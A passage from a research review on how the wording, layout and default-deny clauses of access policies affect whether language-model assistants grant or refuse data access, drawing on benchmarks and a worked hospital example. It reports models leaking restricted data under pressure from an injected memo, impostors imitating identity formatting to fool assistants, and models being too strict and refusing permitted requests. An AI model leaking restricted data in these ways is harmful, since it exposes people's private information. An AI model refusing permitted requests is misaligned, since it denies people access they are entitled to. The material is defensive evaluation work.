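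Longer files do not necessarily reduce compliance if the extra text doesn't add to what the model must do. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the size of a coding agent's instruction file, the position of one target instruction, the number of files, and whether another instruction contradicted the target. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changed how often agents complied. That result covers a single instruction about code, so it is weak evidence about a long policy in which any rule might be the relevant one.

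Layout may also start to matter when the input gets very long. In another experiment, Eliav asked the same five models to look up facts in a fictional reference work. Every layout gave nearly perfect answers up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly from plain lines and 82–87% from the other layouts. But at 512,000 tokens, plain lines were the best layout for Claude Sonnet 5, so the results don't support a general preference for any layout. Few access policies are anywhere near this long, but an assistant's input could be if it includes whole patient files alongside the policy. However, looking up a fact is only one part of deciding who may see it.

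### What happens when the rewrite adds content

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) gives the clearest example of a formal rewrite that helped for reasons other than its formal style. In the study, an AI agent used software tools to follow written office procedures and reach a decision, such as how to classify dangerous goods or whether a business customer passed a check. This resembles applying an access policy because the agent collects facts and compares them with stated criteria, but the procedures did not govern who may see what.

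Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures using the keywords of RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standard that gives words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY fixed meanings. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 60.8% of tasks correctly with the original text and 82.6% with the rewrite. In early trials, they also tried inserting the keywords without other changes. They called the improvement "negligible" but give no figure.

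The successful rewrite also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and explained what to do in unusual cases. Appending a separate list of tool information to the original text added only 0.7 points, so the details seem to help when they appear at the step where they apply. Keywords alone might do so little because they don't clarify the rest of the sentence. In the hospital's example, "Nurses MAY also see the medication" still doesn't make clear which patient is meant or what "also" means.

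The gain of 21.8 points probably overstates the effect. Schabert and Peters corrected the rewritten procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, so some of the added detail may fit those tasks unusually well. The rewritten text also made it easier for the model to guess. When they counted only correct answers from runs in which the model called at least half of the expected tools, the gain was 17.8 points. An access assistant could make a similar mistake by granting a doctor's request without looking up the assignment. It would be right whenever the doctor was assigned, so a test with few unassigned doctors would miss the problem.

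In the same study, Schabert and Peters compared putting the whole rewritten procedure in the system prompt with having software release it one step at a time, which kept the content nearly constant. By the stricter count, releasing it in steps changed DeepSeek V3.2's score by less than a point but raised the score of Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, from 61.0% to 67.5%. Presentation can therefore help a model that struggles to keep track of a long text, although the software also enforced the order of steps and added some instructions.

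Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, compared light structure with fuller content more directly. They gave 72 developers one of two small programming tasks to solve with GPT-4o. A third could start right away. Another third first filled in a simple template with headings such as inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked what must always hold, what must never happen and how to handle unusual cases.

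The resulting programs failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests without a template, 19.7 with the simple one and 11.4 with the longer one. Failures due to unsupported assumptions fell from 58% of the relevant tests to 24% with the longer template. An access assistant makes this kind of error when it fills a gap in the policy with a guess.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The three groups differed significantly in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusted for other factors, the longer template's advantage was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The simple template also added some content, so it changed more than the layout. The task was to write a program that handles many cases, which is less like making an access decision than following an office procedure is.

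Developers without a template overestimated the share of hidden tests they would pass by 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template underestimated it by 22. People who write a policy without spelling out the awkward cases may be too confident that the model will handle them.

Pereira also compared the detailed requirements with a single line such as "avoid code smells" (signs of poor design). The detailed versions made the code more readable but did not reliably help the model solve the problems. For error handling, the score on the stricter tests fell from 81.0% to 76.0% with the detailed paragraph. A likely reason is that the model added checks that the requirement called for but the tests didn't expect. Access rules could have the same problem. Extra detail should help where it clarifies what the organisation wants, but it will do harm if it gets that wrong.

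### Whether if-then wording is itself a problem

The exact if-then rules in the virtual assistant study did worst overall, though they should have done well if added explicitness helps. Tsuchida and colleagues offer a possible reason. They told coding agents to put a marker comment in every function the agents added or changed. They worded this as a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, an if-then sentence and a prohibition. They placed each version at the end of the same project files and ran 86 programming tasks three times. A run counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

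| Model | Direct | With a reason | If-then | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For the first three models, the if-then sentence did significantly worse than both the direct instruction and the one with a reason. The fourth model almost never complied with any version. All four sentences require the same comment in the same places, so missing content can't explain the differences. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional sentence makes the agent first judge whether the condition applies. But the direct instruction also covers only functions "you add or modify", so the agent has to make that judgement either way. Perhaps an instruction that opens with the required action is harder to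 overlook. Each style was tested with only one sentence, so some other feature of the wording could also be the cause.

The result probably transfers poorly to access decisions. The agents had to remember a minor chore while working on something else, whereas a nurse's request for a medication list directly raises the question of whether to allow access. The finding is more relevant to an assistant that does other work with sensitive data and must notice for itself that an access rule applies.

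Older models, at least, seem to have difficulty checking conditions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 707 long instructions based on 50 real AI agents, with an average of 11.9 requirements each. Most of the requirements concern the form or content of a reply, or the use of tools, rather than permission to see data. All 15 models scored lower on conditional requirements than on plainly stated ones, by 13 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, met 58.0% of the plain requirements and 35.1% of the conditional ones.

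That gap alone doesn't show that the conditions caused the failures, because the conditional requirements may have been harder in other ways. Qi and colleagues therefore removed the condition from each conditional requirement that four of the models had failed, so that the requirement always applied. If a model now succeeded, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition. This accounted for more than 30% of the failures. In the rest, the model still failed with no condition to check.

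Smaller models can follow explicit if-then rules fairly well when the task is a simple classification. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether models follow rules such as marking a medical note urgent if it contains the word "saffron", regardless of the symptoms. Models with at least three billion parameters followed the rules 85–96% of the time. As in an access decision, an explicit rule determines the correct answer, but here the condition is a word in a text rather than a fact about the person asking.

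The errors were concentrated in two kinds of cases that also matter for access rules. When a rule required two code words together, three models followed it only 34–48% of the time on one kind of question, but 96–100% on another. Three of the hospital's four rules also require several conditions at once. Models also confused code words with longer words that contained them, such as "velvetwood". They might make similar mistakes if a hospital gives different permissions to a "nurse" and a "nurse practitioner".

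An organisation cannot avoid the problem just by choosing prose, because access depends on conditions in every format. "Patients assigned to them" expresses the same condition as "assigned = yes", and a model that overlooks it in either form will wrongly permit access.

### Familiar words and unfamiliar rules

A model may also understand a rule and still answer from habit. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a short program together with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version they swapped familiar meanings, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In another they kept the usual operations but wrote them with symbols from an obscure ancient script. The results below are for short programs written by people, with one of the two rule notations they tested:

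| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |

The models had little trouble with the notation itself, since most could match formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly. They made mistakes when a rule contradicted a symbol's usual meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided these mistakes on short programs, but its accuracy on complex machine-generated programs fell from 69% to 39% when the symbols' meanings changed.

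Simulating a program is very different from deciding on an access request, and these models date from 2025. But access policies also use many familiar words that carry expectations. Such expectations could explain why some assistants in the virtual assistant study let the homeowner use the meter. The hospital's policy could cause a similar error, because a model may expect an assigned physiotherapist to be able to read the clinical notes. If these expectations are the cause, a new layout won't help much. An explicit sentence about physiotherapists might, although the results with swapped symbols show that some models ignore even an explicit rule.

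These results also count against the idea that models do worse with structured formats mainly because they saw less of them in training, an explanation suggested by both Mondragon and colleagues and Park and colleagues. If it were the main cause, models should do worse with JSON than with prose fairly consistently, but Pereira found no reliable difference in correctness. Unfamiliar symbols should also have caused more trouble than familiar ones with new meanings, but they caused less for all four models in the table.

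Missing content better explains most of the large effects, including the one in the RFC 2119 experiment. It doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 was half as likely to follow an if-then sentence as a direct instruction with the same meaning. Wording evidently has some effect of its own, and the effect varies a lot between models. For Claude Opus 5, the best and worst wordings were 14 points apart, compared with 54 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. An organisation that uses a cheaper model for routine requests therefore has more reason to test its wording than one that uses the strongest model.

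## What a default-deny clause does

A default-deny clause adds a lot to a policy in one sentence. The hospital's four if-then rules settle five of the 24 possible requests, and "Refuse any request that no rule permits" settles the other 19.

### When no rule matches

The hospital has only permit rules so far, but a policy can also contain deny rules. If deny rules take priority and there is a default-deny clause, the policy permits a request if and only if at least one permit rule matches it and no deny rule does.

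Suppose the hospital adds a deny rule for staff with suspended accounts. An assigned doctor who asks for the clinical notes matches a permit rule and gets them. If her account is suspended, she also matches the deny rule and is refused. An assigned physiotherapist matches neither kind of rule and is refused because no permit rule matches.

Without the default-deny clause, the physiotherapist's request has no defined answer. In XACML, the language in which Mondragon and colleagues formalised their policies, a permit rule whose conditions don't hold returns "not applicable" rather than "deny". A rule can also return "indeterminate" if an error occurs, for example because the software can't look up who is assigned to the patient. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) gives a formal account of the language.

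A combining algorithm then turns the results of all the rules into one decision. The algorithm called deny-overrides gives priority to refusals. Slightly simplified, it has five steps:

1. If any rule returns "deny", the decision is "deny".
2. Otherwise, if an error may have hidden a "deny", the decision is "indeterminate".
3. Otherwise, if any rule returns "permit", the decision is "permit".
4. Otherwise, if an error may have hidden a "permit", the decision is "indeterminate".
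5. Otherwise, the decision is "not applicable".

Deny-overrides resolves conflicts between rules and is not a default, so the physiotherapist's request goes all the way to step 5. The outcome then depends on the component that enforces decisions. OASIS, the standards body that publishes XACML, defines three versions of this component. The deny-biased version refuses access unless the decision is "permit", and the permit-biased version grants access unless the decision is "deny". The standard doesn't define what the base version does after "not applicable". The same policy can therefore withhold the notes from the physiotherapist in one installation and release them in another. An AI assistant that makes and enforces its own decisions has no such setting, so the model has to decide what to do when no rule applies.

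The draft successor to XACML, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps this version of deny-overrides. It also includes an algorithm called deny-unless-permit, which always returns a definite answer but ranks permits above denials. Under that algorithm, the doctor with the suspended account would get the notes. To get both a default and priority for deny rules, an author can put a deny-overrides policy inside a deny-unless-permit policy:

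| Rules that match | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only | permit | permit | permit |
| Deny only | deny | deny | deny |
| Both | deny | permit | deny |
| None | not applicable | deny | deny |

An author might instead try to write the default as another deny rule, "Deny everything". Under deny-overrides, that rule matches and blocks all 24 of the hospital's requests. It works as a default only if the system applies the first matching rule and this rule comes last. In ordinary language, the default would be "Deny everything else", where "else" limits the denial to requests that no other rule covers.

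### How much depends on the default

Suppose a model applies the hospital's four rules perfectly but is given no default-deny clause, and grants each of the 19 unmentioned requests with 10% probability. On average, it makes 1.9 wrong permits (19 × 0.1) and decides the other 22.1 of the 24 requests correctly, an accuracy of 92%. If the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one wrong permit is 1 − 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or 86%.

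Larger policies can leave even more to the default. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studied several public policies, including E-Document, which covers electronic documents and permits 32,961 of 600,000 possible requests. A model that granted 10% of the rest would wrongly permit about 56,700 requests, more than the policy permits in total, and would still be 91% accurate.

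The same researchers used a conventional algorithm to infer 35 permit rules for E-Document. With default denial, these rules reproduced the policy's permits well, with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers left unmatched requests undecided instead, the rules settled only 4.8% of possible requests, which means the default had denied the rest. Most of those requests would probably never come up in practice, so the default would matter less often than this figure suggests.

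A default-deny clause applies only when no rule matches a request, so it can't correct a loosely worded permit rule. It prevents none of the five wrong permits that come from reading the hospital's informal text broadly, because a rule permits each request on that reading. A model also has to notice that no rule matches before it can apply the clause, and some virtual assistants failed to do this with a device their policy never mentioned.

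### Why "only nurses" does not mean "all nurses"

Prose policies often restrict access with the word "only", as in "Only nurses may read the medication list". This makes being a nurse a necessary condition for access, but it doesn't mean that every nurse may read the list. Similarly, "Only adults may vote" doesn't give every adult a vote, since voters may also need to be citizens and to have registered.

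As an if-then rule, the sentence becomes "If record = medication list and role is not nurse, then deny", which grants no permission. If this were the hospital's only rule and there were a default-deny clause, nobody could read the list, including the nurses. In everyday speech, most people would assume that at least some nurses may read it. An author who means that should specify which nurses have permission.

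If the hospital added this sentence to its existing rules, a model could misread the sentence as permission for every nurse and show the list to one who isn't assigned to the patient. Or it could misread the sentence as a deny rule for the whole hospital and refuse the assigned doctor, whom another rule permits. If the sentence came from the nursing chapter of a staff handbook, its author may only have wanted to exclude healthcare assistants.

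Ramli and colleagues give an example of one such conflict in XACML, from a policy for a small nursing home. Under one rule, "only" the patient concerned can read a patient record, with an exception for the guardians of minors. Another lets doctors and nurses read any patient record. Ramli and colleagues wrote the "only" rule as a permit rule for the patient, so it doesn't block the doctors and nurses. But a patient who asks for someone else's record then matches no rule, and the result is "not applicable". In this version, "only" has no effect unless the system refuses such requests by default.

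Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how often people and models make mistakes when they turn restrictions into deny rules. One of the researchers and three Claude models read five policies in prose, without the formal rules, and wrote a deny rule for each prohibition they found. Only two policies contained explicit restrictions: E-Document and Workforce, which covers work orders and other matters at several companies. Software checked every deny rule against every possible request. A rule failed if it blocked even one request that the full policy permits.

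| Who wrote the deny rules | Explicit restrictions that failed | Legitimate E-Document requests blocked | Legitimate Workforce requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 (70%) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70% | 78% |

The last two columns show what would happen if an organisation enforced all of one writer's deny rules without checking them. Even in the best case, Claude Opus 5.5's rules on E-Document would block about one legitimate request in six.

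Almost all the failures happened because "only" was meant to apply within one part of the policy, and the deny rule applied it more widely. In 97% of cases, the restriction came from one rule and the permission for the wrongly blocked request came from another. For example, one E-Document sentence reads "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", but another rule lets auditors at the same bank read invoices. All four deny rules based on that sentence failed.

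Limiting a deny rule to one company sometimes helped. In Workforce, one company lets only its provisioning group receive stock-refill notifications, while another reserves them for technician support. The researcher applied the first restriction to everybody, which blocked 20 legitimate requests at the second company. All three models limited it to the right company. But adding the company to all 79 failed rules would have fixed only 11, because most of the restrictions applied to a smaller part of the policy that the formal rules could not refer to.

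The researcher also made the reverse mistake of finding a restriction in a sentence that only gives permission. For example, the researcher turned "The author of an item can read it" into a rule against everyone else reading it. Seven of the 12 deny rules of this kind blocked legitimate requests. Of the models' 113 deny rules, 12 had no effect because they matched no possible request. For instance, one E-Document sentence restricts registered private receivers, but every private receiver in the data is unregistered.

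This test covered writing rules rather than deciding requests, and nearly all of its evidence about "only" comes from two policies. A model that decides one request at a time might notice the auditors' permission and handle the conflict better. Even so, the results are a good reason not to turn every "only" into a deny rule. A permit rule for the sales department and a default-deny clause keep out everyone without a permission of their own, and the auditors can still read the invoices.

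### Tests of stricter wording

An experimenter could measure the effect of a default-deny clause by giving a model the same permit rules with and without the clause and comparing its decisions. The two experiments below vary related parts of a policy, but neither makes this comparison.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, varied how strictly a policy restricted the use of personal data. They asked five models to prepare a product offer by filling in a request to another program. The models could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation but were not supposed to pass these on. The input also contained a memo that put varying pressure on the model to include the data, with the same mix of memos at each policy level. There were four levels:

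- **No visible rule:** the policy did not mention the restriction.
- **General rule:** the policy told the model to minimise the data it used.
- **Named data:** the policy prohibited sending the four items unless their use was authorised.
- **Purpose and priority:** the policy also tied authorisation to the stated purpose and recipient, and put itself above other instructions such as the memo.

Each model had six sessions at each level, for a total of 120. The table gives the number of sessions in which it disclosed at least one of the four items:

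| Model | No visible rule | General rule | Named data | Purpose and priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All (of 30) | 20 (67%) | 18 (60%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (27%) |

Stricter wording appears to have reduced disclosure by 40 percentage points overall, but the whole reduction came from the two DeepSeek models, which went from disclosing data in every session to disclosing it in none. The three Claude models together disclosed data in eight of 18 sessions with no visible rule and in eight of 18 with the strictest policy. With only six sessions for each model in each condition, differences between individual models are very uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures may also be too low, because the software could read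 only 14 of its 24 replies and could not count the rest as disclosures.

None of the four levels is a general default-deny clause, which would read something like "Send no personal data unless this policy permits it". The two stricter policies list the data they protect, so they don't show what a model would do with an unlisted item, such as a home address. The strictest policy also made several changes at once. Much of its effect may have come from its statement of priority, since the memo was pushing the model the other way.

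More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, did state a default in one of their prompts. In policy mining, a model receives a record of past decisions and has to work out the rules behind them. More and Sural gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five artificial datasets of 225 decisions each. In one prompt, they asked for permit rules only. In another, they also allowed deny rules, and explained that a deny rule overrides a permit rule and that any request no rule matches is refused. They then used software to apply the resulting rules to the same 225 requests.

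The rules from the permit-only prompt were 99–100% accurate on every dataset. When the prompt also allowed deny rules, accuracy was 100% on three datasets but 87% and 45% on the other two. The dataset with 87% accuracy contains 29 permitted requests, and the model's rules granted none of them. A policy that refused everything would have had the same accuracy. On the dataset with 45% accuracy, the rules refused about 104 of 118 legitimate requests and granted about 19 forbidden ones. More and Sural had already given the model a second attempt whenever the first result was poor, and kept the better of the two.

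These failures are weak evidence about default denial. The second prompt allows deny rules, but it also has different instructions and a different worked example. It mistakenly suggests that the model could write broad deny rules and add specific permit rules as exceptions. This can't work under deny-overrides, because a deny rule always overrides a permit rule. A model that followed the suggestion could easily produce a policy that refuses everyone. Whatever caused the failures, deny rules gave the model a new way to make wrong denials, and it didn't need them, since permit rules alone had worked almost perfectly.

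The virtual assistant study doesn't isolate the clause either, but the hospital's policy would suit a test that does. A tester could ask all 24 questions many times using the four if-then rules, with and without the default-deny clause, and score both versions against the table of intended permissions. The scoring has to stay the same because the clause also changes which answers follow from the text. For example, the reply "The policy doesn't say" becomes a mistake once the clause is added. If the clause works as intended, wrong permits among the 19 forbidden requests should fall and wrong denials among the five legitimate ones should stay about the same. An increase in wrong denials would suggest that the clause makes the model more cautious even where a rule clearly permits access.

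### The cost of refusing by default

A default-deny clause turns every forgotten permission into a refusal. Suppose the hospital wants physiotherapists to read their patients' notes, but nobody wrote the rule. An assistant that applies the clause correctly will refuse them. A test that takes its answers from the written policy will count the refusal as correct, so the wrong-denial rate won't reflect the missing rule. The physiotherapists will probably complain, and the hospital can then add the rule, whereas people who get too much access are less likely to report it.

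In an emergency, someone who is denied access may have no time to complain. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, argue that denial by default can interrupt care in health record systems where patients decide who may see their data, because access depends on consent that a patient may not have given. In one earlier design they review, even the clinician who wrote a record can lose access to it if the patient has not explicitly consented. Muslim and Grégoire reason from how the systems work and do not measure how often patients come to harm.

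They keep default denial but guarantee some access in advance. The patient and the clinician who wrote a record can always read it. If the patient tries to block that clinician, the software rejects the instruction before it takes effect. Anyone else still needs the patient's consent. These guarantees are permit rules that nobody can switch off, and they can allow too much access. At the hospital, a doctor who wrote a patient's notes and then moved to another ward could still read them, although the hospital wants only assigned doctors to read notes.

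For emergencies, Muslim and Grégoire propose a version of what hospitals call "break-the-glass" access, which lets staff override the normal rules and leaves a record that they did so:

1. A clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically and sends measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen.
2. Software uses fixed criteria to infer the type of emergency from the measurements, and looks up which categories of records are relevant to it.
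3. A separate authority checks the request and issues a digital pass, which covers only those categories and expires after a set time.
4. The record system releases the matching records and logs the use of the pass.

In simulations with artificial data, this procedure held back most of the irrelevant parts of the record and left the clinically essential ones available. It may work less well in real emergencies, where a patient can be in danger before the measurements show it and the list of relevant categories can be incomplete. For example, a surgeon won't see an allergy recorded only under an old dermatology visit unless someone has linked dermatology records to that kind of emergency.

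The emergency procedure also has to bypass the ordinary rules because, under deny-overrides, any matching deny rule would override a permit rule for emergencies. A patient's instruction to deny a particular doctor access would be one such rule. If an organisation instead wrote "except in an emergency" into an AI assistant's system prompt, the model would have to judge from the conversation whether there was an emergency, and anyone who wanted a record could claim that there was one. Muslim and Grégoire's design avoids this weakness by requiring measurements from the patient and approval from a separate authority.

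## How often models break access rules when the format is fixed

A model can make the wrong decision even when the rules are clear and cover every case. Several groups of researchers have measured how often this happens by giving models the same rules in a single format. Their tests give an idea of how much error remains with ordinary sentences or formal database commands, and how much other measures can reduce it, but they can't show which format is best.

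### Two simple rules about company records

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) uses an invented company with 45,233 employees as a test. An assistant answers questions about staff, such as their age, salary or department, under two rules: employees may see their own data, and the only others who may see it are their supervisor and the human resources department. The prompt gives these rules in ordinary language with examples, along with the record in question and the records of five other employees. The assistant must reply with either the requested item or a fixed refusal.

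Seven models each answered 10,500 questions, half of them from people without permission:

| Model | Wrong permits (of forbidden questions) | Wrong denials (of permitted questions) | Malformed or made-up answers (of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 19.2% | 35.9% |
| Grok-2 | 33.5% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 55.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
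| Phi-4 14B | 47.3% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 28.9% | 13.7% |

Six of the seven models gave out data in at least a third of the cases where they should have refused. The seventh, GPT-4o mini, did so less often, but mainly because almost half of its answers to forbidden questions were malformed or made up.

The rules are very short, so their complexity probably didn't cause the failures. The models seem instead to have followed common expectations about what is private, although the examples in the prompt may also have played a part. Llama 3.3 handled 97% of questions about salaries correctly but only 49–57% of questions about anything else. As half the questions came from people without permission, a model that answered everything would score about 50%. Llama 3.3 apparently protected salaries and gave out nearly everything else. Similarly, GPT-4o handled 99.9% of questions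 about salaries correctly but only 61% of those about departments. The company's rules make a colleague's department as confidential as their pay, but few real companies do this.

Supervisors are always entitled to their staff's data, but GPT-4o answered only 59% of their questions correctly, compared with 84% of all permitted questions. Grok-2 answered 81% of supervisors' questions correctly, compared with 96% of all permitted questions. When people ask about themselves, the assistant only has to compare two names, but to recognise a supervisor, it has to look up the supervisor's name in the employee's record and match it with the person asking. The hospital's condition that a nurse must be assigned to the patient requires the same kind of lookup.

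Fazlija and colleagues also had users pretend to be someone else. The prompt identified the real user in a line set off by exclamation marks, and some impostors copied that style in their own messages. R1-Qwen answered correctly in only 14% of these cases, and no model exceeded 51%. Here the models misjudged who was asking, so better-written access rules would not have helped much.

### Rules that combine, and rules that are hard to find

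Models make more errors when a request depends on several permissions at once. OrgAccess, a benchmark that Sanyal and colleagues published in 2025, tests this with 40 types of permission that belong to roles in an invented organisation. Each test gives the model a role's permissions and a request in ordinary language, and the model must grant the request in full, grant part of it or reject it. Requests involve three permissions in the medium set and five in the hard set.

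Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess. Its F1 score, averaged across the three outcomes, was 0.29 on the easy set, 0.23 on the medium set and 0.20 on the hard set. On the medium and hard sets, the F1 score for full access was zero, so the model did not correctly identify any request that deserved full access. Klisura and colleagues say the model tended to default to rejection, which suggests that wrong denials were the main problem, but they don't report the rate of wrong denials or wrong approvals. They add that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, also struggled with interacting rules when Sanyal and colleagues tested it.

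Their own main test uses database permissions. They took two public collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, which models answer by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. They added four roles to each of the 233 databases: one can read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of each table, and one very little. The rules are GRANT statements, the commands administrators use to give permissions. A database denies any access that hasn't been granted, so default denial is built into this format, but applying the rules correctly requires knowing this. The model must either write the query or refuse. A policy engine supplies the correct answer for each of about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

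Models often made errors at the boundary between permitted and forbidden data. In one example, a user could read the names of employees and departments but not salaries, and the model still wrote a query for the average salary. A hidden column in a readable table is in effect an exception to a permission, and a model that checks only whether the user can read the table will miss it. Models also refused some valid queries. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then added the forbidden query. An assistant that can see the data could similarly refuse a request and then answer it.

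Longer policies also made the decisions worse. When a GPT model decided in one step on BIRD, its F1 score for refusals fell from 0.81 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.63 with policies of about 22,700. Length may not be the only cause, because long policies usually belong to large databases, where many tables and columns have similar names.

It isn't clear whether wrong permits or wrong denials increased. Klisura and colleagues report that when a second model checked the query, 33.0% of queries under long policies were wrongly permitted. But they also report that this two-step version refused 97.4% of forbidden queries, which leaves only 2.6% of them wrongly permitted, and that 53.4% of its refusals were justified. If 39% of all queries were forbidden, the unjustified refusals would make up 33% of all queries, which matches the reported rate of wrong permits. The same calculation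 reproduces the other published rates for both prompting methods, with the forbidden share between 36% and 39%. The reported "leakage" may therefore be wrong denials. If not, the 97.4% recall and 53.4% precision must describe permits instead of refusals.

Hierarchies can cause wrong permits even after special training. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) tested models trained to consider the user's role, using numbers that encode each role's place in a hierarchy. One system combined two Llama 3.1 8B models. When the organisation's structure changed from "Basic" to "Office", the system's accuracy rose from 79% to 87%. Its rate of wrong denials fell from 24% to 5%, but its rate of wrong permits rose from 16% to 26%. On a second, synthetic dataset with the "Basic" structure, the same kind of system had rates of only 3% for wrong permits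 and 2% for wrong denials.

In a long policy, the model also has to find the relevant rule. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, studied this with 300 invented business emails that ask for confidential information. Each email has a matching rule in an ordinary sentence, such as one that restricts the financial details of a deal to finance, accounting, compliance and certain executives. The researchers varied which rules the prompt contained. The table gives the share of correct decisions, where half the emails deserved a permit:

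| Rules in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini, no worked examples | GPT-4o-mini, two worked examples | Llama 3, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| The matching rule only | 84% | 90% | 87% |
| All rules | 78% | 85% | 60% |
| Rules from permitted cases only | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Rules from denied cases only | 64% | 77% | 61% |
| A summary of all rules | 70% | 82% | 70% |

Giving the models the matching rule helped, but giving them the complete set was no better than giving them none, and for Llama 3 it was much worse. When Hemken and colleagues had software pick the one rule that looked most similar to the email, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 52%, barely above chance, because the software often matched irrelevant details such as email addresses. A wrong rule can therefore do more harm than a missing one, which matters for any organisation whose assistant is given only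 the extracts that seem relevant from a searchable policy document.

Hemken and colleagues don't split the errors into wrong permits and wrong denials. For emails that should have been permitted, they counted any reply containing the word "allowed" as correct, which would include "not allowed".

### Requests that deserve a partial answer

Some requests should get a partial answer. A hospital receptionist may need to know that a patient has had tests but not what the tests found. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) call this graduated disclosure in *Contextual Candour*. They divided company records into eight layers of sensitivity, from public summaries to board decisions, and clinical notes into six. Each role may learn facts only from certain layers. In a company record, an intern gets the first layer, a department manager the first six and an executive all eight.

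The prompt describes these levels in words and includes the whole record with all its layers mixed together. The model should then answer as fully as the user's role allows. A reply counts as a leak if it conveys at least one forbidden fact, even as a paraphrase or a rounded number. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human reviewers on 29 of 30 checked for leaks. The table gives the share of replies with a leak:

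| Model and method | Company records | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rules in the prompt | 46.5% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large 3, rules in the prompt | 28.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.1, rules in the prompt | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reply filtered by the same model | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reply filtered by GPT-5.1 | 10.4% | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained with penalties for leaks | 6.3% | 9.7% |

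These rates understate the risk because they include users who are allowed to see everything. Executives make up a quarter of the company test and medical staff a third of the clinical one, and replies to them can't leak anything. Without these users, GPT-5.1's rates would be about 24% and 40%.

Srivastav and colleagues don't report wrong denials separately. They score GPT-5.1's replies as correct 96% of the time for company records and 94% for clinical notes, and unjustified refusals should lower those scores. But a reply that leaves out permitted details still counts as correct if everything in it is true, so giving a manager only the details an intern may see wouldn't lower the score.

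When the researchers changed the prompt to limit replies to 50 words but kept the same rules, the untrained Qwen model's leak rate on company records fell from 46.5% to 23.9%, and its correctness rose slightly. A short reply has less room for facts that the user shouldn't get.

### A list of prohibitions

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) uses nine prohibitions that begin with "The user must not" or "The request must not". They apply to everyone, so this isn't role-based access control, though several protect confidential data. A model reads each request before it reaches a company's AI system and has to name the prohibition the request breaks, if any. Some of the 225 requests are permitted but sound suspicious. For example, one prohibition covers temporary session files, and a harmless request asks for the user's own files to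 be stored temporarily.

The best of six open models, gpt-oss-120B, got 55.1% of the requests right. That score counts a correctly blocked request as an error if the model cites the wrong prohibition. Scored only on whether it permitted or denied each request, the model was right 72% of the time. It let through 8% of the forbidden requests and blocked 46% of the permitted ones, so it was mostly too strict.

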